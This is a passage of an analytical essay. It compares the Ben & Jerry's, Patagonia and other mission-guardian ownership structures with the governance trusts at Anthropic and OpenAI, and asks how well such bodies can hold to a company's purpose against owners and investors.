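In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he had founded. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, about 2% of the total. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. The company was worth about $3 billion, and the family expected it to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year from profits it did not reinvest.

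Anthropic's Trust also has votes without a significant economic stake. The important difference from Patagonia is who receives the money. If Patagonia's directors choose a more expensive fabric because it pollutes less, the smaller dividend goes to Holdfast, which exists to reduce pollution and has no private owners. Delaying a model at Anthropic would cost investors and employees money, and many of them bought or earned their stock hoping for a gain.

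Patagonia could arrange its ownership this way because one family owned the company and was willing to give it up, and because the company did not need to sell stock to build factories or data centers. The arrangement is only four years old, and family members and their close advisers oversee the trust. No one yet knows how the trust will be run once the people who remember the founder's wishes are gone.

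### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

Ben & Jerry's has the longest public record of conflict between mission guardians and an owner. Unilever bought the company outright for $326 million in 2000. The independent directors got their powers from a contract, the merger agreement, rather than from a special class of shares like Anthropic's Class T.

Under that contract, the board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the brand's name, according to campaign slides published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. The directors whom Anthropic's Trust elects have no comparable protection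 against the Trust.

Relations grew worse after the dispute over sales in the West Bank, which ended in 2022 with Unilever getting its way. In November 2024 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, accusing it of censoring the brand's statements on Gaza and other subjects, which Unilever denied. The directors say Unilever forced out the brand's chief executive in 2025, while Unilever says he resigned. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit that September. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the brand had lost the independence that the merger agreement was supposed to protect in perpetuity.

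By then, Unilever was preparing to turn its ice-cream business into a separate company, Magnum. In October 2025, Magnum's chief lawyer wrote that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer eligible to serve. In a letter that December, Ben & Jerry's independent directors (2025) called the accusations against her meritless and unanimously refused to ask for her removal, a decision that should have been final under the contract.

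Magnum instead changed the rules about who could serve on the board, and could therefore say that it had not removed anybody. It introduced a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted the years directors had already served. The limit ended the terms of Mittal and two others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to the parent company.

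Magnum also stopped funding the brand's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which joined the directors' lawsuit in March, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the charity and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the judge read the 26-year-old merger agreement as not allowing the independent directors to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and claim certain missed payments for themselves.

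Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). It says she appointed friends to the board and directed about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign to intimidate her for supporting Palestinian rights. The claims are unproven, but if Magnum is right, the contract had a serious fault, because it let only a director's own colleagues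 ask for her removal.

In late October the founders were exploring a deal to move Ben & Jerry's into an employee stock-ownership plan. The deal would need Magnum's consent, and Magnum told reporters that the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Cohen said that all he could do was try to put more public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

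Anthropic and OpenAI are better protected because their charters contain the power to elect directors. But Delaware law lets bylaws set qualifications for directors, so term limits or conflict-of-interest rules could narrow a purpose body's choices without changing its right to vote. California's agreement gives the OpenAI Foundation a veto over bylaws that particularly harm its Class N stock. Anthropic's Trust might have to argue in court that a new rule defeated its rights under the charter. It would probably win if the rule left it with no realistic candidates, but it would have a harder case if the rule excluded only its best candidate.

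### What AI companies share with these cases

The five cases differ in ways that help explain their results.

| Body | Economic stake | Purpose | Company's need for outside capital | Who can enforce the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | A stable company, plus grants for science and humanitarian causes | Low; drug sales pay for growth | A Danish regulator |
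| Hershey Trust, in 2002 | About a third | One school for poor children | Low | The state attorney general and a court |
| Reuters Founders Share Company | None | A short list of editorial principles | Moderate; it is a listed company with one dominant owner | Mainly the trustees themselves |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | About 2% | Protecting the company's environmental values | Low | Little outside enforcement that the public can see |
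| Ben & Jerry's independent board | None | A social mission that the contract allows to evolve | Complete dependence on its owner | The directors, in limited ways after the 2026 ruling |

OpenAI's Foundation looks most like Novo Nordisk's, since both have more control than their stakes would normally give them, make charitable grants and answer to public officials. Anthropic's Trust is closer to Patagonia's and to the Reuters company, which have votes but little or no financial stake.

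*Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) found that size and research activity improved results at foundation-owned companies but did not have the same effect at others. Both AI companies are large and spend heavily on research, so they may benefit in the same way. The study measured business performance, so it supports the view that a purpose body need not ruin an AI company but does not show whether it will make one safer.

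AI companies differ from most of these cases in their need for capital. Thomsen and his co-authors warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth with their own cash. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money. Special voting shares keep that money from diluting a purpose body's votes. But both companies still have to keep investors willing to buy, which Patagonia's directors don't have to do.

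AI companies' staff are also harder to replace. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to a rival and resume the same work within a week, which a chocolate factory's workers could not all do.

IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that many countries where foundations are common rely on courts or regulators to supervise foundation boards, but that some do this better than others. The Danish results come from a country with low corruption, a public register of industrial foundations and an authority that supervises them. Two attorneys general play a similar role for OpenAI's Foundation, while only Anthropic and some of its stockholders can enforce Anthropic's Trust.

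The purposes of the two AI bodies are also much harder to measure. Hershey's trustees could count the children in the school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could track the company's share price. Benefit to humanity has no comparable daily measure, and a company can look successful while it takes a serious risk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted late, after the share price had fallen for more than a year and investors had lost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company still had its medicines and could try to recover. If a purpose body at an AI company waits for equally clear evidence that its directors have misjudged a model, the harm may already have happened.
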